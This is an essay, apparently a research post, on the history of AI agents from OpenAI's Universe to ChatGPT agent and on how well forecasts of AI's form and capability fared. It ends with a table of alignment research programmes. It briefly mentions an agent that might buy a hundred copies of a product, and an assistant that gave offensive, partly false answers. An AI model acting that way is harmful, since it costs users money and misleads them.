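Far more people foresaw agents than foresaw the chat assistant, but most of them were wrong about how developers would build agents. Six of the ten predictions of a talking computer from 1950 to 2021 included software that acts for its user, as did most of the forms of AI that safety researchers imagined. Yet agents that ordinary people could use arrived about two years after ChatGPT, and developers made them by giving language models tools and further training. OpenAI had tried to build agents more directly in 2016.

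### Learning to use a computer from scratch

On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform where an AI agent could practise using a computer as a person does. The agent received the screen image up to 60 times a second and responded with key presses and mouse movements. It needed no special access to the programs it used, so the same agent could in principle learn any task people do on a computer. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a thousand environments, most of them small browser games.

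The agents learned by reinforcement, and for many games separate software read the score off the screen and used it as the reward. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could carry its experience from one game or website to the next. AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go, but it couldn't play a different board game after being told the rules. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply what they had learned to a new problem.

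Jack Clark, who worked on the release, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Import AI, that the strategic battleground in AI was now environments and computation, though most people thought it was fixed datasets (Clark, 2016).

World of Bits was the part of Universe that dealt with websites. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) argued that games lack the realism of material that people make for their own purposes. A starter set, Mini World of Bits, had 80 small tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In a harder task, the agent was given a flight's details and had to find the flight on a booking site. The researchers used stored copies of the pages so that the agents wouldn't book real flights. OpenAI hoped that agents would eventually manage people's email and calendars and look up things they didn't know, which is close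 to how it advertises its agents today.

The early results were good on fast, simple games. After an hour of training, an agent playing Pong at four times the usual speed scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. Agents also did well on several racing games. Reinforcement learning failed on some of the web tasks because the agents struggled to find a sequence of actions that earned a reward. OpenAI solved those tasks by training agents to imitate recordings of people. It admitted that mastering all of Universe was far beyond the methods of the time.

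### Why the agents rarely found the reward

In Pong, somebody scores every few seconds, so even a player who moves at random soon gets feedback. But an agent using a booking site gets no reward until the whole booking is right.

Suppose a booking takes ten correct actions in a row, and the agent could click or type 20 different things at each step. Acting at random, it would succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. At 60 actions a second, it would need about 54,000 years to get its first reward. If it understood the page well enough to narrow each choice to two sensible options, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, or roughly every three minutes.

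In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) described this problem for tasks such as booking flights and replying to emails, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. They extracted a rough outline from a human demonstration, such as "click on a text box, then type something", and let the agent explore only within it. This used each demonstration much better than plain imitation did, but people still had to demonstrate the tasks.

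People can usually book a flight on an unfamiliar site because they can read the labels and know what a departure date is. The agents of 2016 had to learn all of this by clicking.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on OpenAI's World of Bits, told Patel in October 2025 that the project was "way too early" because the rewards were too sparse to learn from (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which he thinks has to come first. He also called the field's period of training agents on games a misstep. Even at the time, he wanted something more like an accountant and couldn't see how games would lead to one.

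Schulman judges Universe more kindly, calling it a deeply correct idea that came about a decade too soon, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He also thinks that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built a model about as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, the ingredient Universe lacked was available within two or three years of its release to anyone who knew what to look for.

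Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's later agents, gives a simpler explanation in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Chu guesses that the company now uses something like 100,000 times more computing power, and credits the success to scale. But scale alone would probably not have made the 2016 method work. In the booking example, 100,000 times more practice would cut the wait for the first reward from 54,000 years to about six months, for one site. Chu's figure also includes the computing power used to train on text, and Chu adds that a model must already be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning helps.

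### From language model to agent

The agents that shipped came from a longer process, which starts with text and leaves rewards for acting until the end.

1. Developers train a base model to predict text. It learns what fares, forms and calendars are, and how to write code, before it has taken a single action.
2. Instruction tuning teaches the model to treat "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday" as a job to do.
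3. Developers describe some tools to the model, such as a flight search. To use one, the model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format, giving the tool's name and the details it needs ("Lisbon" and the date). Ordinary software runs the search and pastes the results into the model's input. This is a tool call.
4. A scaffold repeats the process. It gives the model each result, asks for the next action, and continues until the model reports that it has finished or needs help.
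5. Developers use reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely.

Hobbyists could combine the first four steps as soon as GPT-4 came out in March 2023. One scaffold, Auto-GPT, let the model set its own next instruction to pursue a goal. It attracted a lot of attention that spring, but it often got stuck repeating itself. Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time, it will complete 20 actions in a row only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per action, it will succeed 90% of the time.

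Misha Laskin, who runs the start-up Reflection AI, likewise said in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* that language models had breadth but lacked the depth to finish long tasks reliably. At the time, the best coding agents could fix fewer than a fifth of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test.

In May 2024 Schulman told Patel that he expected models to move from suggesting single functions to carrying out whole coding projects, partly because developers would train them on longer and harder tasks. Most training data still covered one step at a time. Four months later OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and then used the same reinforcement learning method for agents.

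Coding and mathematics suited this training because software can check the results, for example by running a program's tests. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) gives this reason and adds that business customers pay well for such work, so developers assign more people to improving it. The tests supply the reward, as the on-screen score did in Universe. Unlike the agents in Universe, the model can already write a plausible program before the training begins, so it earns some rewards from the start.

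For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI put a text browser, a visual browser and a command line on one virtual computer and set the model hard tasks. It rewarded the model for finishing them correctly and efficiently, but didn't tell it when to use each tool. The model learned, for example, to read about restaurants in the fast text browser and then switch to the visual one to check for a free table. Sequoia Capital quotes another member of the team, Edward Sun, as saying that training ran hundreds of thousands of these virtual computers at once. Clark's forecast about environments and computation therefore came true, but only after a fixed collection of text had supplied most of the knowledge. The team code-named the part that controls the computer "World of Bits 2".

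### The products, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Product | What it added | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | calls to other companies' services | a small group from a waiting list |
| July 2023 | Code Interpreter | writing and running code on the user's files | ChatGPT subscribers |
| March 2024 | Devin, from the start-up Cognition | planning and carrying out software jobs | selected customers |
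| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | control of a screen, mouse and keyboard | developers |
| January 2025 | Operator, from OpenAI | shopping and booking in its own browser | subscribers paying $200 a month |
| February 2025 | Deep Research, from OpenAI | long reports from many web pages | subscribers paying $200 a month |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, from Anthropic | editing and testing whole software projects | programmers |
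| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operator and Deep Research in one | paying users |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | longer office tasks | every plan, on desktop |
| September 2026 | Dots | continuing duties, without a new request each time | subscribers paying $100 a month |

OpenAI combined Operator and Deep Research partly because users' prompts showed, once again, that people wanted a single product instead of separate ones. Many users asked Operator to research a trip and then book it. Operator was good at clicking but poor at reading long articles, and Deep Research was the reverse.

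ChatGPT agent could work for up to an hour, and users could interrupt it or take over the mouse. It still had trouble choosing dates from a drop-down calendar, a task that recalls the flight bookings of 2016.

Progress was fast after that. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents couldn't do the work of an employee or intern because "they just don't work", although he used coding agents every day. He expected fixing them to take about a decade. In March 2026 he said on the No Priors episode *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI* that people took a single agent for granted and could now run several at once. The change in tone is striking, although the remarks are compatible, since he was talking about general office work in October and mainly about programming in March.

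As of late 2026, agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also carry out research and handle purchases and paperwork. For large projects, developers run teams of anywhere from a handful to thousands of agents that divide up the work. These teams resemble the "bureaucracies" Kokotajlo described in 2021.

### What *AI 2027* got right about agents

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) was published in April 2025, when Operator was already on sale. In its scenario, companies advertise agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet. These agents ask before buying anything, and few people use them regularly. Specialised coding and research agents get less public attention but begin to change their professions. The coding agents take instructions through workplace chat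 programs such as Slack and make large code changes on their own. All these agents make ridiculous mistakes, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded these passages themselves and judged most of them correct. They pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip, and that the product struggled to find regular users. Claude Code's revenue was running at over $500 million a year by September 2025. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found two small errors. Programmers used Slack and Teams less than the scenario suggested, and coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it described.

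These grades seem fair, but the predictions about form were not very difficult. They looked only a few months ahead and mostly described better versions of existing products. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that a model would be trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. They called this an easy prediction, and it was already true when they published it.

They were less accurate about speed. They compared the measurable predictions with what happened and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the story takes about 18 months. The individual measures varied a lot:

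- They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion.

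AI Futures Project later raised the overall figure to about 75%, on a preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026.

By November the same forecasters thought that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic earlier than the scenario had predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times faster, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They based this on an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The calculation covers only one company, and METR's range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. It also measures something different from the February grades, so the scenario could have been too fast about test scores and too slow about the effect of agents on AI research.

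Other forecasts of the period also predicted the form AI would take better than the speed of its progress. Altman predicted that agents might join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as a miss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He was proud of having called agents "the next stage of scaling" in March 2025, but his figures for what they would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. He found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Progress they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

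### Existence, order and route

The table shows how accurate some of the main forecasts were about whether agents would come, whether they would come before or after chat, and how developers would train them.

| Forecast | Agents would come | Order | Training route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 1995 | yes | talking and acting together | wrong: one user's past activity |
| OpenAI's Universe, 2016 | yes | acting first, by implication: wrong | half right: rewards, but no training on text first |
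| Gwern, 2016 | yes | tools first, by implication: right | half right: learning by acting |
| Drexler, 2019 | yes, for set tasks | not given | wrong: a separate system for each service |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | yes | chatbots in 2022, useful assistants in 2026: right | mostly right: text, then rewards, but from games |
| Schulman, May 2024 | yes | chat was already out | right: rewards on longer tasks |
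| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | already out | chat was already out | right: text, instructions, then coding and web tasks |

Everyone in the table expected agents. The demand was obvious, since people have long paid others to run errands and make bookings. Predicting agents probably rates a 2 or 3 for difficulty on Arb's scale.

The order was harder to predict, and few people tried, but in hindsight there were good reasons for chat to come first. A user can ignore a bad reply, but a bad purchase costs money. Isa Fulford of the ChatGPT agent team told Sequoia Capital that Deep Research could only read, which limited the harm it could do, while an agent might buy a hundred versions of a product to make sure the customer was satisfied. An agent also has to get a long series of actions right, while a chat assistant needs to produce only one good reply at a time. Forecasters could have worked out both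 points in 2016, but they could not easily have known that developers would find a vast supply of free training material for language and almost none for using a computer to run errands, so OpenAI had to ask volunteers to record themselves using Universe.

Whether chat or agents came first was also less clear inside OpenAI than to the public, because ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, which could already search the web.

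Nearly everybody who wrote before GPT-3 failed to foresee how agents would be trained. They had seen programs learn Atari games and Go by trial and error, and no language model had yet done anything as impressive. Even Kokotajlo, writing after GPT-3, expected agents to practise on games. In a passage of *AI 2027* set in January 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain trains its second agent on "lots of video games" as well as coding and research tasks.

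## Is the form of AI harder to forecast than its capability?

The form of AI is probably harder to forecast than its capability, at least until a product settles into a standard design, but the evidence is thinner than ChatGPT's history suggests. Forecasters can extrapolate from past measurements of capability, whereas form depends on what designers try, what companies permit and what users turn out to like. But people have also been badly wrong about capability, and they tend to describe form in more detail, which makes form look harder to predict. Hardly anyone has asked forecasters about form in advance and then scored their answers.

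### What scaling laws leave out

The main reason to expect capability to be easier is that developers can measure it and extend the trend. When a language model predicts the next word, its loss is high if it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the average loss falls very smoothly as a developer uses more computation, *C*, as long as the model and its training text grow too:

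loss ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. A company can therefore estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), which Anthropic published nine months before ChatGPT came out, argued that this smooth overall trend hides sudden changes in particular abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher did little better than chance on the MMLU exam questions, but the version with 280 billion weights got 60% right. The paper compared this to the weather, since the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on one day.

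Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing marking. Suppose an addition has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right only 0.8% of the time. That rises to 8% if it gets 53% of digits right, and to 81% if it gets 95% right. These per-digit rates are invented, but they produce almost exactly the jump that GPT-3 showed. A forecaster who counted correct digits would have seen the ability coming.

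OpenAI similarly used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, and the prediction was close. It also reported a test on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Some specific abilities can therefore be predicted, mainly by a developer that has smaller models to measure.

Nobody has found a curve like the loss curve for predicting products. Ganguli and colleagues thought it might be impossible to predict which applications would succeed, although a company could still expect better models to pay off on average. They named chatbots as one application, along with search engines, summarisers and translation systems, but they could not have used a loss curve to predict which of these would reach a billion people. They also printed a conversation with Anthropic's own assistant, but as an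 example of unpredictable output. When the researchers asked it for something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong.

Their account of AI Dungeon, an adventure game that ran on GPT-3, shows how users can change a product's form. Players found they could get the game to discuss any subject, and some used it as a general language model.

### Radio before broadcasting

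Older inventions give the same impression. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1996) collected cases of inventions that already worked but whose makers could not foresee their uses. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first declined to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. Lasers and optical fibre later transformed that business. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

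Radio is the closest parallel to ChatGPT, because people misjudged who would use it and how. Guglielmo Marconi developed it to connect points that wires could not, such as a ship and the shore. He expected to sell it to steamship companies, navies and newspapers. These customers wanted their messages to be private, so it was a fault that anyone with a suitable receiver could listen in.

By 1915 engineers could send speech over long distances without wires. That year J. J. Carty, a leading telephone engineer, predicted that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string a wire, and would feed calls into the existing network. Rosenberg writes that a future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasts, the Sunday sermon, since only preachers regularly addressed a mass audience.

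David Sarnoff, who worked for Marconi's American company and later ran its successor, RCA, instead pictured radio as a household appliance that would bring people music and news. In 1920 he estimated that RCA could sell a million "radio music boxes" at $75 each within three years.

Meanwhile Frank Conrad, an engineer at Westinghouse, was playing records over the air from his garage near Pittsburgh. A local department store began advertising receivers to people who wanted to hear his broadcasts. Westinghouse saw that it could sell many more receivers if it gave people something to listen to, so it opened the station KDKA in November 1920. Two years later the United States had more than 500 stations. RCA sold about $83 million worth of sets from 1922 to 1924, slightly more than the $75 million Sarnoff had forecast.

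Even Sarnoff did not fully foresee the form radio would take. He thought the companies that made radio sets should pay for the programmes. Instead, the telephone company AT&T began selling airtime in 1922, and American radio came to depend on advertising. Britain funded a single broadcaster, the BBC, through a licence fee that listeners paid. The transmitters were much the same in both countries, so nobody could have worked out from the equipment who would pay for the programmes or what listeners would hear.

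Rosenberg gives several reasons why this keeps happening. New inventions usually start out primitive. In the late 1940s, when a leading computer filled a room and needed 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes, the head of IBM rejected the idea of a large market for computers. An invention may also need another that doesn't exist yet, as the laser needed good optical fibre. And people tend to see a new technology as an addition to an old one. They expected railways to bring traffic to the canals, and Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". In 2016, the companies that planned a separate chatbot for every shop were thinking in a similar way.

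Form becomes much easier to predict once an industry has settled on a design. William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in the 1970s, observed that companies making a new kind of product try many designs until one becomes the standard that customers expect and rivals copy. They called this the dominant design, and found that companies then compete more on cost and quality. In the 1880s, some typewriters had separate keys for capital letters, and many hid the line being typed. After Underwood's machine of the late 1890s, most had a single keyboard with a shift key and showed the words as the typist wrote them. The economists Giovanni Dosi and Richard Nelson likewise treat shared design concepts as an important part of what an industry knows, in a chapter quoted in Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*.

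Timing, habit and marketing help determine which design wins, so the winner is hard to foresee and need not be the best one available. But in 2023, after Google and Anthropic had released assistants much like ChatGPT, it was fairly safe to predict that the next year's assistants would also have a chat window. Progress in capability didn't stabilize in the same way.

Mack's lecture notes, *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, list three categories from the historian David Nye: prediction deals with fundamentally new devices over the long term, forecasting with improvements to existing technology over less than ten years, and projection with new models over less than three. Gates's 1995 description of a conversational agent was a prediction. Someone who wrote in early 2025 that ChatGPT would learn to book restaurants was making a projection. If we compare a prediction about form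 with a projection about test scores, form will look harder to forecast simply because the device is new and the date is further off.

### How many bits of surprise?

There is also a good case that form isn't harder to forecast. People predicted conversation with computers for decades, and nearly everyone expected agents. Capability forecasts failed too, most obviously in the two years before ChatGPT. Rosenberg's own collection includes a similar failure from 1940, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Piston engines at the time weighed just over one pound per horsepower, and within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4. The committee understood what the engine was for but overestimated its weight per horsepower by a factor of almost 40.

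Rosenberg's evidence also has a selection problem, which he partly acknowledged by calling it "anecdotal". He deliberately chose important inventions, and the stories are memorable because somebody misjudged the invention. He would have left out an invention that people used as its maker expected.

How finely people describe the outcome matters as well, and a little arithmetic shows how much. If a forecaster gave an event a probability *p* and it happened, the surprise in bits is

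surprise = log₂(1/*p*)

A coin that lands heads gives one bit of surprise, and two heads in a row give two bits. The numbers below are invented.

| What happened | Probability that the forecaster gave it | Surprise | Surprise for someone who spread the probability evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed a capability threshold (yes or no) | 60% | 0.74 bits | 1 bit |
| One exact product design won, out of ten | 10% | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
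| The product used some kind of conversation (yes or no) | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

As the last column shows, the forecaster did slightly better than an even guess on capability, and exactly as well as an even guess on both questions about form. Form looks more than four times as surprising as capability in the first two rows, but that comparison is less fair because the second question had ten possible answers and the first had only two.

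We can also split the exact design into parts. Suppose the forecaster gave conversation a 50% chance, a single general model a 40% chance if the product was conversational, and a trained persona a 50% chance if both were true. These probabilities multiply to 10%, and the bits add up to 3.32, with 1 for conversation, 1.32 for the general model and 1 for the persona. People who say "nobody foresaw ChatGPT" are counting all 3.32 bits, rather than only the bit for conversation, as people do when they say "everybody foresaw it".

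Capability can also be hard to forecast if the question is precise enough. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that the best score on some test will fall between 71% and 72%, and if it does, the surprise is 4.32 bits. Superforecasters in 2022 did worse than that on a yes-or-no question, giving a 2.3% chance to what happened at the mathematical olympiad, a surprise of 5.4 bits.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr replied to Rosenberg that people hadn't lacked imagination. They had imagined routine space travel and all-powerful central governments, but the world had developed differently. Mokyr thought we can often say what won't happen (an insect weighing 300 pounds won't survive) but that narrowing the possibilities "does not amount to prediction". Narrowing still reduces uncertainty, and the reduction can be measured in bits. If 16 designs seem equally likely and a forecaster correctly rules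 out 12, the remaining uncertainty falls from four bits to two. The writers who foresaw conversation but not the single general model had done some of this narrowing.

### What graders found in older forecasts

Researchers have graded large sets of old technology forecasts rather than relying on famous mistakes. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to testing the question directly. Wise compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about changes in the technology itself.

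This supports the view that form is harder to forecast, but only indirectly, because the "effects" of a technology include social changes that have little to do with a product's design, and a prediction about a new machine may describe its form as well as its performance. Wise also found that expertise in a field didn't make people's predictions about it more accurate, which is consistent with OpenAI's own staff being surprised by ChatGPT's success.

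For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge 100 forecasts about the rest of the century that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, but no more than 50% were right in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, defence and health. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

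Some forecasts in that field described products. Kahn and Wiener's list included two-way pocket phones and home computers that communicate with the outside world. A strong trend can therefore help forecasters predict a product's form as well, when it makes an existing product small or cheap enough for ordinary people. It helps less when the product has no earlier version.

Other research also suggests that forecasts are more accurate when they are based on measurement. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. People usually forecast the form of AI by judgement,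 because there is seldom a number to extrapolate.

Trends alone are not enough, however. The programmer Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists and found that Kurzweil, who relied on exponential trends, was right about 7% of the time. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who relied on detailed knowledge of his industry, was right about half the time. Kurzweil had a trend for computing power, but he still had to guess what people would do with it.

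Military technology seems to be an exception to the rule about long horizons. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, graded forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020 and found them quite accurate. One possible reason is that armed forces tell manufacturers what they want years in advance, whereas nobody gave OpenAI a specification for ChatGPT.

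All these studies can grade only forecasts clear enough to check. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study for the US Department of Defense that warned against forecasts with no date, measure or testable event. Claims about form are often this vague, so graders probably have to leave many of them out. The claims about form that they can grade may be unusually good or unusually easy.

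State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 forecasts that the annual report has made and graded since 2018, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. By the report's own labels, 10 of the 18 research forecasts and 9 of the 16 industry and media forecasts were right. Both shares are 56%, so this record shows no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The labels match the distinction between capability and form only roughly, since an industry forecast may be about investment and a research forecast about a laboratory's reputation. The report also grades its own forecasts, sometimes leniently. It predicted that small image-recognition models would match the record score, and counted this as correct when one came within 1.4 percentage points. None of its nine forecasts from the autumn of 2022 mentions a chat assistant, though one was that a company such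 as OpenAI would receive a large investment, which Microsoft made in January 2023.

### Test scores and revenue since 2024

Surveys since 2024 have asked the same people about benchmarks and about AI's effects in the world. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes one that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly enthusiasts. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

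| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
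| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

If people know how uncertain they are, about 80% of their ranges should contain the outcome. The share was 81% on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% for revenue. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after publishing, so the last figure in the OSWorld row may be slightly out of date.

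Part of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is far too low.

The benchmark forecasts also look a little better than they were, because the nearly perfect overall median combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

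Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third in this contest, published her scorecard on Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion. But a year later, her capability forecast, about the length of software task AI could handle, was the first to fail. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best model in January 2026 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she had guessed 24 to allow for faster progress.

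Her revenue forecast for 2026 looks better so far. She expected the three companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, with an 80% chance of more than $60 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Those two companies' total of $118 billion is already above her forecast for all three. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters had noted that a straight-line extension of the trend would put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion by the end of the year. They doubted the trend because they found it hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, which on these figures it has since done.

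Other people have expected too much revenue. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that AI revenue might reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales within a year, and nobody could show that this had happened. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* argues that forecasts about older technology were also generally too optimistic, although mobile phones did better than some of their promoters expected.

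These forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so no simple correction would fix them. The errors were also about adoption, because a forecaster could know exactly what a product will look like and still misjudge how many people will pay for it, as happened at OpenAI in 2022. Revenue forecasts therefore support the claim that AI's effects in the world are harder to predict than test scores, but they provide little evidence about how hard its form is to predict.

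The gradings of *Situational Awareness* come slightly closer. Graders in 2026 found Aschenbrenner largely right about the growth of computing power and investment, and about what models could do. The only prediction one grader marked as clearly wrong was that models with downloadable weights would fade while closed ones kept a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese downloadable models were about three to six months behind. This was a mistake about how models would be deployed, made by a forecaster who was doing well on capability. But it is one claim by one person, and a reader of the grading objected that the verdict was too harsh, given how far behind the downloadable models still were. Aschenbrenner also made a good forecast of form when he expected chatbots to turn into agents that work more like colleagues.

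One of Cotra's tasks for 2026 shows how AI can have the capabilities for a task without there being a working product that does it. She gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, food and cake. In August she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that every component seemed to be there, but that she couldn't find anyone who had clearly used AI to do this. She suspected it might be possible with more setup and more spending on computation than a child's party would justify. By contrast, AI systems had already got perfect scores at that summer's mathematical olympiad. She added that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

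### What a fair test would need

None of these surveys settles the matter, because none included questions about form, and neither did the next AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists that survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI helps people with their work, and public opinion. It also reports that Kokotajlo, who had described the coming products well in 2021, finished 41st of 413 in the 2025 contest. That is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the same people are good at forecasting both form and capability.

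A fair test would ask forecasters about the form of AI in advance, with a fixed list of answers and a date for resolving each question. In 2021, for example, somebody could have asked which general AI language product would have the most users on 31 December 2023, and offered six answers: a writing tool inside other software, a search engine, a chat assistant, a voice assistant in a phone or speaker, an agent that carries out tasks, or something else. The question would need a rule for products that fit two answers, such as a search engine with a chat window, and a named person to apply that rule.

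Each form question would need a matching capability question with the same date, forecasters and number of answers. Here that could be the best score on the MATH test at the end of 2023, divided into six bands that seemed about equally likely at the time. Spreading the probability evenly over six answers gives 2.58 bits of surprise. Giving the right answer 30% gives 1.74, a reduction of 0.85 bits. If forecasters consistently achieved a smaller reduction on form than on capability, form would be harder to forecast in a sense that doesn't depend on how finely anyone describes it.

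One pair of questions would prove very little, since a single product launch can decide the answer. A better test would use dozens of pairs, covering products from several companies and dates from one to ten years away. The State of AI Report has begun to publish forecasts that could be adapted for this, such as whether Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule about who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. These forecasts are specific and the report grades them the following year, but they don't include probabilities or matching questions about capability.

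The list of answers is the hardest part to get right. In 1915, a careful person writing a question about the future of the wireless telephone might have listed ships, remote islands, the army and newspapers as possible answers, leaving broadcasting under "something else". The test should therefore use lists from several people who work separately. It should also record how often "something else" is the correct answer, because a forecaster can get full marks for choosing it without knowing what the product will be.

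## What should alignment researchers do if form is hard to forecast?

Most alignment researchers should probably study the kind of AI companies are building now, and favour problems that would still matter if the product changed. A smaller group should prepare for AI that works quite differently. Researchers in several earlier programmes expected the wrong product but still did useful work, usually because they had picked a problem that many kinds of AI share.

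### Six programmes and the forms they assumed

| Programme | Form it assumed | How far the results carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed oracles, from the 2000s | one superintelligence that answers a few trusted operators | hardly at all to public chat, more to agents that developers test in closed environments |
| Assistance games, 2016 | a helper that works beside one person and has to infer the goal | slowly: a Minecraft helper by 2025, with chat assistants still only a proposal |
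| Preference learning, 2017 | a simulated robot or a player of Atari games | almost completely: it became RLHF |
| Gridworlds, 2017 | an agent that learns by trial and error on a small board | the problems carried over, but the tests needed rewriting |
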